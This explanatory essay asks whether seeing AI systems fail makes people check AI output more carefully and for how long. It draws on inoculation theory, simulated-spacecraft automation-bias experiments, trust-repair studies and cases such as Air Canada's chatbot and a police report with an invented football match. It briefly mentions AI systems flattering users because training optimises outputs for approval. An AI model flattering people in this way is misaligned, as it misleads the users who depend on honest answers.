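# Do visible AI failures make people rely on AI more carefully, and for how long?

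## What it would mean for a failure to protect people

AI systems that answer questions, such as chatbots and the summaries above search results, sometimes give wrong answers that look just like right ones. Some people who act on those answers later discover the mistake, and many more hear about it from them or from the news. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study whether people who have seen a system fail use it more carefully, how long the care lasts, and whether it improves their decisions. The hope that failures protect people draws on inoculation theory, an account of persuasion from the early 1960s. It holds that seeing a weak form of a bad argument, along with an explanation of what is wrong with it, helps people resist stronger ones later.

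A small-claims case from Canada illustrates the question. On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced rates for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38, then applied for the reduction and did not get it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided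 "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A year later the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

Suppose that Moffatt, or somebody who read about the case, uses a chatbot again a month after learning of the error. Remembering that the answer on bereavement fares was wrong will not help much, since the airline may have corrected it by then. Opening the linked page before paying would help, on this website and on others like it. The person could also give up chatbots for good, which would prevent a repeat but would also mean losing every correct answer they would have had. Or they could carry on as before. "Be more careful" is too vague a lesson to measure, because Moffatt had not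 been careless. On the day of the first booking they telephoned the airline to ask how large the discount would be, and heard that each fare would be about C$380. There is no evidence that the agent mentioned when a customer had to apply, and the call did not correct the chatbot's mistake.

### Trust, reliance and checking

A visible failure is an AI error that a person recognises as an error. Air Canada's chatbot failed on November 11, but the failure became visible to Moffatt only when the airline's employees explained the real policy. The person must also know that an AI system produced the error, and sometimes people do not. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a written report to the group advising on safety at a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United. *Inspection of police forces' contributions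 to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, confirmed that no such match took place and recorded one interviewee's account that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had denied that the force used AI for the report, but he later acknowledged in a letter to MPs that it had, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Until the link to Copilot became public, people could read that the match was fictitious without learning anything about AI.

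The failure was first-hand for Moffatt, who encountered it while using the system. It is second-hand for everyone who has only heard or read about it.

Trust is what a person believes or says about how dependable a system is, while reliance is whether they accept, check or reject its output. Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI tool to read the totals off scanned invoices and rates its dependability at nine out of ten. When she catches it reading 1,180 as 1,780, her trust falls and she lowers the rating to six. But the following Friday she has forty invoices to enter before five o'clock, and she relies on the tool as much as she did the week before, accepting all forty totals without checking them.

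If four of those forty totals are wrong, she has accepted wrong output four times, which is overreliance. If she had ignored the tool and typed everything in by hand, she would have avoided the four mistakes but also rejected thirty-six correct totals, which is underreliance. Checking means looking at independent information before accepting an output, in this case by comparing each total with its scan. That would catch the four errors and keep the thirty-six correct totals, but it would take much of the time she bought the tool to save. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is not checking in this sense, because both answers come from the same source.

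There is good reason to measure trust and checking separately, because people who trust an AI system less may not check it more. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it and about 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers, but the two responses were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). That interval doesn't rule out a weak link. The respondents were mainly students, nearly half of them in computing, and they described their own checking, which nobody observed.

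### McGuire's theory and its two ingredients

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, the psychologist William McGuire (1961) started from beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. He called these cultural truisms. He reasoned that people tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs, and that they avoid arguments against truisms so successfully that they never practise defending them. As a result, they are very confident in these beliefs but very easily persuaded to doubt them. McGuire compared them to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy until the first serious infection.

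McGuire described two ways to protect such a belief. A supportive defence gives more reasons in its favour, which he expected people to dismiss as belabouring the obvious. His alternative, the refutational defence, is the equivalent of injecting a weakened virus. A message of this kind on annual check-ups first acknowledged that the belief was obviously true, then mentioned two objections that people sometimes raise (for instance, that the visits would swamp medical facilities), and then answered each in detail.

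The method has two parts. The first is threat, the recognition that one's position is vulnerable. McGuire wrote of the "shock value" of discovering that a belief is less secure than one thought, and he expected the shock to interest people in defending it. Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, suggest treating threat as a threshold: resistance needs a certain amount of threat to start, but more threat does not necessarily increase it. The usual way to produce threat is a forewarning, a plain statement that somebody is going to challenge what you believe. The second part is the weakened attack together with its refutation, which gives people a way to answer the real attack.

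Later researchers extended the theory from truisms to contested political and health issues, and then to misinformation, where the technique is called prebunking. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) describes a version for climate change. It warns people that some groups try to cast doubt on the scientific consensus, and explains that one of their methods is to present a large group of "fake experts" to make it look as if scientists disagree. The false message is "weakened" in that its fallacy is already exposed when people see it. Much prebunking now teaches people to recognise a technique, such as the use of fake experts or misleading emotional language, rather than rebutting a single claim. This approach is attractive because there are far more false claims than ways of misleading people.

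### Where the analogy is loose

An AI failure can supply the threat, since somebody who has lost several hundred dollars to a wrong answer needs no forewarning. But nobody controls the strength of the dose. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review of the field, describes the ideal dose as strong enough to activate a person's defences but too mild to persuade. Moffatt met the chatbot's error at full strength and believed it, which is closer to catching the disease than to being vaccinated. The analogy can still hold, because recovery from a disease can also leave immunity, and Compton and van der Linden report that researchers now use inoculation as a therapy for people whom the false message has already reached. People who read about a failure in the news are in one way better placed than Moffatt was, because they get the wrong answer together with the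 correction and lose nothing, but they may also feel much less threat.

The missing refutation is a more serious gap. The interviewee in the West Midlands case called the invented match "an AI hallucination", which is about as much explanation as most failures get. People can't use that label to spot the next error. The match had two real clubs, a real competition and a date, as a genuine fixture would. *Vaccination against misinformation* treats a sense of threat as necessary but not sufficient for resistance, so by this theory a failure that only alarms people may leave them poorly defended. Compton and van der Linden count feedback among the things that help people tell manipulation from honest messages, but feedback is often missing too. The bookkeeper who accepts a wrong total may never find out.

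Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies McGuire's theory to teaching people about AI and argues that merely telling students that hallucinations exist amounts to a supportive defence. That seems mistaken, because a supportive defence doesn't mention any attack. A general warning about hallucinations is closer to a forewarning without a refutation. Komissarov's practical objection still holds, because the warning gives students no way to counter a hallucination.

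AI systems also differ from propagandists in that they are usually not trying to persuade anyone of a falsehood. Prebunking can teach people to recognise propagandists' tricks because propagandists reuse them. Komissarov points out that an AI system's distortions come from how it works, including training that optimises its outputs for users' approval, rather than from an adversary's strategy. Some of these distortions, most clearly flattery, recur in a recognisable form. But a misread invoice or a non-existent football match may have no telltale style, and then the only defence is to check the facts.

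The aim also differs. McGuire wanted people to keep believing in annual check-ups, whereas a chatbot user who has just seen a failure should give up the belief that the answers need no checking and learn a skill in its place. Komissarov acknowledges this difference and presents the whole application to AI as untested.

### Four tests and three views

The claim that "failures inoculate" is testable only if it means that the resulting caution lasts, extends to new kinds of error, applies more to wrong answers than to right ones, and shows in what people do.

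Caution protects people only if it lasts until the next error, and how long that is depends on the use. For comparison, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* that prebunking with texts or videos can still have an effect after a month. They use "decay" for any decrease in an effect over time, whatever the cause. This neutral meaning is useful here because people can have good reasons to relax. If Air Canada has repaired its chatbot, for example, a customer may be right to check its answers less than before. Fading caution counts against inoculation only where the system is still making mistakes.

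Protection needs to carry over to new kinds of error because the next error will seldom resemble the last. McGuire thought that people facing an objection they had already seen refuted would mainly reuse the refutation, while those facing an unfamiliar one would depend more on having been shaken into looking for support for their beliefs. A customer who has learned to open the link under a chatbot's answer has a good defence against one sort of error. It is much less clear that the same experience would lead that customer to look up a football fixture mentioned in a police report.

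To protect people, caution has to fall on wrong answers. Suppose four of the bookkeeper's forty totals are wrong, and she becomes wary and types ten of the invoices in by hand. If she picks the ten at random, she will on average remove one wrong total and nine right ones. If she has noticed that the tool often misreads faint scans, her ten might include all four wrong totals. In both cases she accepts thirty totals instead of forty, so someone who counted only acceptances could not tell the cases apart. Psychologists use "discrimination" for the ability to tell right output from wrong, and "response bias" for a general tendency to accept or reject output.

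Protection requires a change in behaviour, so we can't infer it from people's awareness that AI makes mistakes, though people easily do, including in court. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google liable after one of its AI Overviews, the summaries that its search engine generates, wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. PC Gamer reported that Google claimed at the hearing that most users would know AI-generated information "should not be blindly trusted". Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* explains that the court rejected the defence that users have a duty to verify, partly because an overview reads as a self-contained answer and carries no visible warning. Google may well be right about what users know, but the bookkeeper knew it too and still accepted all forty totals.

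There are three views of what people do after a visible failure. One is that they learn to check the system's answers and keep doing so. Another is that they are wary for a while, then relax as the system keeps producing answers that look fine. The third is that they reject the system's good advice along with the bad, even where the system outperforms the human alternative. Researchers call this third pattern algorithm aversion.

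## The view that failures teach lasting caution

The case for this view starts from how little people seem to change when they only learn facts about AI. Komissarov, who teaches online courses on working with AI, argues that a student can know that chatbots invent things and still accept whatever they produce. Komissarov cites older psychological research in which teaching people about their biases did not reliably change their behavior.

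On this account, learners go through three phases. At first they are enthusiastic about the system and accept its output. Then an error has consequences for them. For example, they hand in an essay with an invented citation, and the embarrassment acts as what McGuire called threat. Finally they become calibrated, which for Komissarov means deciding whether to accept each output, verify it or consult a human expert. Komissarov's central claim is that instruction can't replace the second phase, because students who have been fooled by a hallucination are more resistant than those who have only heard about hallucinations.

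If that is right, teachers should arrange for students to see AI fail. Komissarov's courses begin with creative tasks, where a bad answer does little harm, then move on to factual tasks and finally to personal ones. Students also sort tasks by risk and get feedback on their choices. A course like this could improve on accidental failures because the teacher controls how much failure students see and can explain what went wrong.

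Komissarov describes two students who seem to have gone through all three phases. One, a strong programmer, let an AI system design a whole application and accepted the design without review. During a live demonstration, an unusual input made the program give wrong results without any error message, which the student called "humiliating". From then on, the student designed the structure, wrote the tests, and used AI only for individual functions. The other student asked an AI system about a statistical method and got extensive praise, but a classmate immediately found a basic error in the design. That student now asks the AI what is wrong with an approach before asking for approval. Strictly speaking, only the programmer learned to check the AI's work, by writing tests.

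These stories come from a course with 57 students in autumn 2025. The course had no comparison group, trust was not measured before and after, and the person observing the students knew which pattern the theory predicted. Komissarov acknowledges these limits and says a proper test would randomly assign people to failure-based teaching, facts-only teaching or no teaching, then measure their behavior after a delay. Researchers in Berlin had already compared experiencing failures with being warned about them in roughly this way, though with a much simpler machine and almost no delay.

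### A spacecraft and its automated assistant

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran experiments with a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within limits. When a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The aid was very different from a language model, and the experimenters decided beforehand when it would fail.

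The simulation recorded which readings each operator checked before accepting a diagnosis, so the researchers didn't have to ask. Tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. Operators also had two side tasks, noting down a value every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared, so each check took attention away from other work.

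An aid like this can lead people into two kinds of error. In an omission error, the aid gives no alarm and the operator, relying on it, overlooks a real fault, as when a driver misses a turn because the satnav gave no instruction. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, as when a driver follows the satnav into a closed road.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one from the analysis for not following the procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then practised on ten faults. The aid worked perfectly for half of the students, but for the other half it raised no alarm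 for two of the ten faults. These failures were visible because the students had to write down every fault they noticed, and an experimenter told them how well they had done after each twenty-minute unit.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained fourteen faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly. During this time, the students who had experienced failures monitored the system more closely even when the aid showed nothing wrong, clicking about 19 times a minute compared with 14 in the other group. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth fault. Among students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault until a reading had passed its outer limit, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

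The aid missed another fault three faults later, and this time the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. Experiencing one failure had apparently made the warned-only students more cautious, which the warning had not done. This is the best evidence for Komissarov's second phase, and it is stronger than a classroom anecdote because the experimenters controlled who experienced a failure and when.

The groups were tiny, however. The percentages represent eight of ten students against two of eleven at the first missed alarm, and two of nine against two of eleven at the second. Students who met two unannounced faults in training also got some practice at spotting them, and part of their advantage may have come from that practice rather than from caution.

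### Caution stayed with the part that had failed

At the fourteenth and last fault, the alarm worked but the diagnosis was wrong. About 74% of the students sent the wrong repair order, and the rate was almost the same in both groups. Throughout the test, both groups had opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, so experiencing missed alarms had not made the students more careful about diagnoses.

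By that point, everyone had experienced two missed alarms in the test itself. Roughly four in five students caught the second one, but at the next fault roughly three in four accepted a wrong diagnosis from the same aid, so many must have done both. These students responded sensibly to the kind of failure they had already seen, but not to a different kind.

An earlier companion study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) found the opposite pattern. According to Bahner and colleagues, students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. But they did not look at the system any more often while the aid reported that all was well, so they could have overlooked a fault that the aid failed to report. The researchers noticed this second result only in an exploratory analysis and designed the 2008 experiment partly to test it.

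Bahner and colleagues consider such specific caution desirable in principle, because people should trust the dependable parts of a machine more than the undependable ones. That is reasonable when a part is dependable, but in the 2008 test the diagnoses had just not failed yet, and the students had a general warning that the aid might fail. The researchers advise that training include a failure of each main function. This is easy for an aid with two functions, but it would be hard to list the main functions of a chatbot that people use for law, arithmetic and travel bookings.

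### One early failure in a two-hour session

The 2008 experiment could not show whether caution lasts when the aid works well for a long time. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, examined this with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the simulation. All the students first trained by hand and had to pass a test on a second day before the experiment. They were also told that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

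The researchers then divided the students into four groups of 22. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for two groups and correct for the other two. It then gave either five correct diagnoses in a half-hour session or twenty in a two-hour session, followed by a final wrong one. All the students expected five half-hour blocks, so none could guess when the session would end.

Nine of the 44 students who had not encountered an earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The researchers also compared checking in the two-hour groups, counting only the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. Students who had encountered the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. This gap did not appear to narrow over the four half-hour blocks.

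Trust fell sharply after the early failure, then rose slowly as the aid worked properly. The researchers estimate that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. Trust can recover much faster. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a driving-simulator experiment with twenty people, it was rising again ten seconds after a failure. The Berlin students kept checking while their trust recovered, and Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. This is the most encouraging result in the series for anyone who hopes that failures protect people, because users who say they trust a system again may still be checking it.

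*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the journal version of the study, reports the errors by group, which makes the result look less secure.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed it, no earlier failure | Students who followed it, failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

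Almost the whole difference comes from the half-hour sessions. After two hours and twenty correct diagnoses, three students who had not seen an early failure followed the wrong advice, compared with two who had. Groups of 22 are too small to show that the protection had faded, and the researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. But these figures give no real support to the claim that the protection lasted. Even the combined result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance on the researchers' test if one more student who had seen an early failure had followed the final diagnosis.

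The evidence that caution lasted therefore depends on the checking figures. The early failure changed the checking rate by about five percentage points, and students in both groups checked nearly everything. It did not significantly change how long students took to confirm or reject a diagnosis.

### People who looked and still followed the aid

Opening the right readings did not always stop students from following the aid when it was wrong. Of the eleven students in the 2010 experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other five had opened all of them, and those readings contradicted the aid.

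The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the student had just seen. Four of the five could not correctly recall the readings. Three of those four said nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. The fifth student understood that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall the readings they had checked. Reichenbach and colleagues use the term "looking-but-not-seeing" for cases where people keep up the routine of checking but stop paying attention to the results.

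The same thing happened on a larger scale in another experiment that Manzey and colleagues report in the 2012 article. Of its 56 students, 42 used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked by hand. After eighteen correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 followed it, while 13 of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of those eighteen had opened all the necessary readings first. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during normal operation, evidently because something did not fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

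This makes it harder to measure whether a failure has made people careful. A lawyer who opens every cited case but only glances at the first page would count as checking in a click log and in most surveys. The 2010 experiment suggests that an early failure reduces this kind of error as well as the simpler kind, since only two students with an early failure made either. But there were too few errors to tell which kind it reduced more.

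### Why the students may have been easier to teach

Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects develop over months and years in real workplaces, whereas their experiments had to produce them within a couple of hours. A later experiment trained 45 people on a similar simulated control task and tested them a week later. The differences in trust from the training disappeared during the test session. People who had trained with missed alarms were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, which agrees with the Berlin finding that people become cautious only about the function that failed.

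The students also knew how to do the aid's job. They had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before using it, and the 2010 and 2012 experiments admitted only those who passed a test. In McGuire's terms, they already had the means of defence and needed only the threat, which the failure supplied. Moffatt also had a way to check the chatbot's answer, because the airline's real policy could be opened with one click. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction or an unfamiliar area of law may be alarmed by an earlier failure and still have no way to judge the next answer.

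Checking was also easy, since for most faults it took only two to four readings to show whether the diagnosis was right. When checking took more effort, students did less of it, even though they had instructions to check everything. In the experiment with 56 students, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the faults that were easiest to verify and 91.1% for the hardest, where they also had to try out a control and watch what happened. Students with the most highly automated version of the aid skipped the most steps on the hardest faults. Operators also got quick, obvious feedback on mistakes, which few wrong answers from a chatbot provide. If a repair order was wrong, the warning light stayed red and the operator had to control the subsystem by hand until a correct repair was finished.

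Finally, the researchers paid engineering students (€40 in the 2008 experiment and €70 in the later ones) to operate a machine and told them to cross-check it. This could have made a failure look more effective than it would be elsewhere, because everyone already regarded checking as part of the job. It could also have hidden some of the effect, because students who open 92% of the readings without experiencing a failure have little room to improve.

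Manzey's review with Raja Parasuraman, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that automation bias, the tendency to make omission and commission errors with imperfect aids, affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. Experiencing failures during training made some errors rarer but left others as common as before, such as accepting wrong diagnoses after training on missed alarms.

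### Language models

Research on language models shows some signs of the same effect, but the studies have weaker designs. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students, of whom 160 had repeatedly come across case citations that an AI system had made up, 140 had done so occasionally and 80 never had. Students who had repeatedly come across them rated their own manual checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who never had.

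We would expect that large a difference if failures teach people to check, but also if they teach nothing, because students find out that a citation is fake by looking it up. Students who check more will discover more fakes, and some of the 80 who said they had never met one may have cited several without knowing. The survey measured checking and encounters with fakes at the same time, so its results can't separate the two explanations. The Berlin experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters decided who would meet a failure.

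Other surveys fit less well with the view that failures teach lasting caution. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted the output of language models without checking it, and more than half reported making mistakes at work because they relied on it too much. If both figures are shares of the same employees, at least 16% reported both. Some of them may have been describing a habit they dropped after the mistake. Still, if one bad experience reliably made people careful, we would expect less overlap between the two groups.

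The closest thing to a training experiment is a 2023 study in which Mozannar and colleagues taught people where a model tends to fail. Their procedure searches a model's results for types of question it often gets wrong, turns each type into a rule (such as not using the model for a certain kind of equation) and has people practise with the rules. The training made people more accurate when they classified images with a computer-vision model's help, but it did not help when they answered exam-style questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that is now several generations old.

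Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. In their user study, teaching people about failure patterns made them better at predicting whether the model would get a question right, but the combined accuracy of person and model showed no gain. They point out that someone may correctly judge that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. The Berlin students, who could diagnose a fault without the aid, did not have this difficulty.

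Stringham and colleagues also measured how much there is to teach. They calculated each question type's coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall within that type, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors in all, and gets 10 questions of one type wrong and 20 right, that type has a coverage of 10% and an error ratio of 0.5. The researchers considered a type worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of those questions wrong.

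On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, five skills passed this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, only one skill passed, covering 11.2% of its errors. A person who learned that one lesson perfectly would still have no specific warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Two models and one set of problems are limited evidence of a trend, and sorting the problems differently might reveal patterns that the skill labels miss. But if the errors of better models do fall into recognisable types less often, users will learn less from each failure they notice about where to expect the next one.

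## The view that the lesson fades

On the second view, the caution that a failure creates fades as people keep getting good answers. They may stop looking for errors even if they remember the failure and know where to expect errors. Moffatt, for example, could remember every detail of the bereavement fare and still stop opening the links after thirty uneventful conversations with chatbots.

### How skipping a check gets its reward

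Checking takes effort every time but helps only when the output is wrong. If a system is right 95% of the time, nineteen checks in twenty find nothing, and skipping one of those nineteen saves effort and does no harm. Psychologists call the resulting habit "learned carelessness". *Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery in Flight Management Tasks* (Lüdtke, Osterloh and colleagues, 2010) describes how it develops. People follow a safety precaution several times, encounter no hazard, and begin to skip it. Each time they skip it and nothing bad happens, the habit grows stronger.

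Their example is a cockpit system in which pilots and air traffic controllers exchange route changes as data instead of by voice. The controllers' reply to a new route may contain further changes, so the pilots must check the route and altitude again before they press "Engage". In their scenario, a faulty fuel pump forces the aircraft to descend to 10,000 feet or lower, but the reply contains the standard altitude for that stretch, 11,000 feet. A crew that has seen many unaltered replies may engage this one without checking it. Lüdtke and colleagues built this habit into a computer model of a pilot but had not yet compared its predictions with real crews. *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness* (Lüdtke and Möbus, 2005) describes an earlier study at Lufthansa's flight training centre, which also used a model to work out which errors such shortcuts could cause with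 a light aircraft's autopilot. This work explains how carelessness could arise but doesn't measure how quickly.

Reichenbach and colleagues applied the idea to their simulated spacecraft, assuming two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis raises trust, so people put less effort into checking, and if nothing bad happens, they put in a little less the next time. In the second, a failure lowers trust and increases checking. Each correct diagnosis after a failure should therefore weaken the failure's effect, so the researchers expected students to follow the final wrong diagnosis more often after twenty correct ones than after five. They found no such difference. The students' reported trust in the aid recovered, but they kept checking its diagnoses and hardly changed how they used it.

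### What counting does to a failure

Caution can also fade in a careful user who keeps count of a chatbot's right and wrong answers. Suppose 19 of the first 20 answers were right, so the user estimates that the chatbot is right 95% of the time. One visible failure lowers that estimate to 90.5% (19 of 21). After 20 more answers that seem right, it rises to 95.1% (39 of 41), slightly higher than before the failure.

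If a share *p* of the answers so far have been right, it takes *p*/(1 − *p*) right answers in a row to return to that share after one failure. That is 19 answers for a record of 95% and 99 for a record of 99%. A longer record makes the drop smaller but doesn't change the number of answers needed. A user who has seen 190 right answers in 200 goes from 95% to 94.5% after a failure, which they would barely notice. Recovery time depends on how often someone uses the system. Someone who asks a chatbot forty questions a day could regain their earlier trust by the next morning, while an occasional user might stay wary for months. The exception is a system that the user had never seen fail, because no run of right answers can restore a perfect record.

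A lower estimate of the AI's reliability protects people only if it is low enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose the bookkeeper needs one minute to compare a total with its scan, and a wrong total takes fifteen minutes to correct later. Checking saves time if more than one total in fifteen, or 6.7%, is wrong. With a record of 19 right in 20, she expects 5% to be wrong and doesn't check. A failure raises that to 9.5%, so she starts checking. After ten right totals it falls to 6.5%, and she stops. Her caution has lasted for ten invoices, though her reasoning was sound throughout. If a wrong total took an hour to correct, the threshold would be one in sixty. She would have been checking before the failure and would continue for about a hundred invoices after it.

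### Errors that nobody notices

The weak point in this reasoning is that wrong answers can seem right. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong and the user notices a quarter of them. The user counts the other errors as successes, so the system looks 97.5% accurate when it is 90% accurate. Given the costs above, the bookkeeper should check a tool that gets 10% of totals wrong, but she sees an error rate of 2.5% and doesn't check.

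Her habits also affect how many errors she notices. While she compares every total with its scan, she finds all ten. Once she stops, she finds only the errors that look odd, so the tool's record appears to improve. A person can go from justified caution to unjustified confidence in this way while the system stays the same.

A better system can make the problem worse if its remaining errors are harder to spot. Suppose an update cuts wrong answers from 10 in 100 to 5, but users now notice only a fifth of them instead of half. The errors users see would drop from 5 in 100 to 1, so they would think the system had become five times as dependable when it was only twice as dependable.

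People who can't judge an AI's answers have to estimate its reliability some other way. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites an experiment by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback on a system's performance fell back on rules of thumb, which can produce both overreliance and underreliance. One such rule appears in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), in which 300 people classified pictures with the help of a simulated AI. Half of them saw a mix of familiar animals, such as cats and horses, and obscure ones, such as the ptarmigan and the markhor. The other half saw ordinary shapes mixed with shapes the researchers had invented. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the AI was right, but anyone could recognize an obvious error, such as calling an octopus a snake.

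As the AI got more of the familiar pictures wrong, participants also followed it less on the unfamiliar ones. This is reasonable if the system is about equally good at both. But a history teacher who asks a chatbot about medicine might judge its medical answers by how well it does on history. A long run of good history answers would then make the teacher less cautious about the medical answers, even though caution was still warranted.

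### When relaxing is correct

A simple count assumes that all the answers came from the same system. If the developer has since replaced the model, an old failure is weaker evidence about the current one, and a sensible user gives it less weight. Returning to old habits is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

Pareek and colleagues tested how people respond when told that an AI system has improved. Their AI was accurate in the first phase, inaccurate in the second and accurate again in the third. Just before the third phase, some participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility or promised to do better. Others saw a notice that developers had updated its model, and a comparison group saw no message. Better accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. After the update notice, trust rose above its starting level, although the AI was equally accurate for every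 group. The AI had become more accurate, so participants who relaxed after the notice were not wrong to. Outside a laboratory, people seldom know which errors an update has removed, and the same notice could make them relax about errors that remain.

### How quickly trust comes back

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) report an experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 general trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, participants rated their trust in the model and the reliability of that answer. Trust dropped immediately after the error and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, much more slowly than rated reliability did.

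On a logarithmic curve, trust rises by the same amount each time the number of answers doubles, whether from one to two or from eight to sixteen. The share of right answers follows a similar curve. Two right answers followed by an error make a record of 67%. The record reaches 80% after two more right answers, 90% after seven, and 95% only after all seventeen remaining answers are right. Someone weighing the evidence fairly would therefore regain trust slowly, so slow recovery needn't mean that people hold a grudge. The gap between the two ratings is also less surprising given that a correct fourth answer is reliable whatever happened on the third, while trust in the model has to take account of both.

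Some participants nonetheless expressed lasting distrust in their comments, and Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may "irrevocably damage" people's ability to judge how far to trust a model. That is a strong conclusion, given that the curve was rising over seventeen questions.

The researchers also tried three ways of repairing trust: showing the model's confidence in each answer, explaining what the system could do, and giving users some feedback and control. Trust recovered equally well with all three, but every participant got one of them, so the experiment can't show whether any was better than nothing. An explanation did help in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot experiment with only 19 people in each group. Trust fell after the robot did something to break it. By the last measurement, the mean trust score was 7.89 among participants who had received an explanation, almost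 back to its earlier level, and 6.21 among those who hadn't.

The timing of an error matters too. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases, each time before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. The trust they reported fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. In the Berlin study, by contrast, an early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust.

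Kahr and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional error. This is also what we would expect if people kept count of how often the AI was right. An error on the second case would leave a record of one in two, while an error on the twelfth would leave eleven in twelve. Most people who now see a chatbot fail have already used chatbots many times, so the failure is more like a late error. If the result carries over to them, many will change their behaviour only a little after a failure, leaving little change to fade.

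People probably don't give every answer equal weight, however. If they did, an error's position would make no difference, because thirteen right answers in fourteen is the same record in any order. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an error's position in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. Their 364 participants watched a classifier label 14 images in a military or social media moderation scenario. The classifier made either no mistakes or one, on the first image, the last image or one in between. Participants rated their trust only after the last image. Both the timing and the severity of the mistake influenced trust, and the researchers warn that designers could exploit this by arranging outputs to "end on a high note". If recent answers do carry extra weight, the effect of an old failure will fade faster than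 the counting example implies. Earlier experiments with robots had conflicting results. In one, failures at the end did the most damage, and in another, severe errors at the beginning did.

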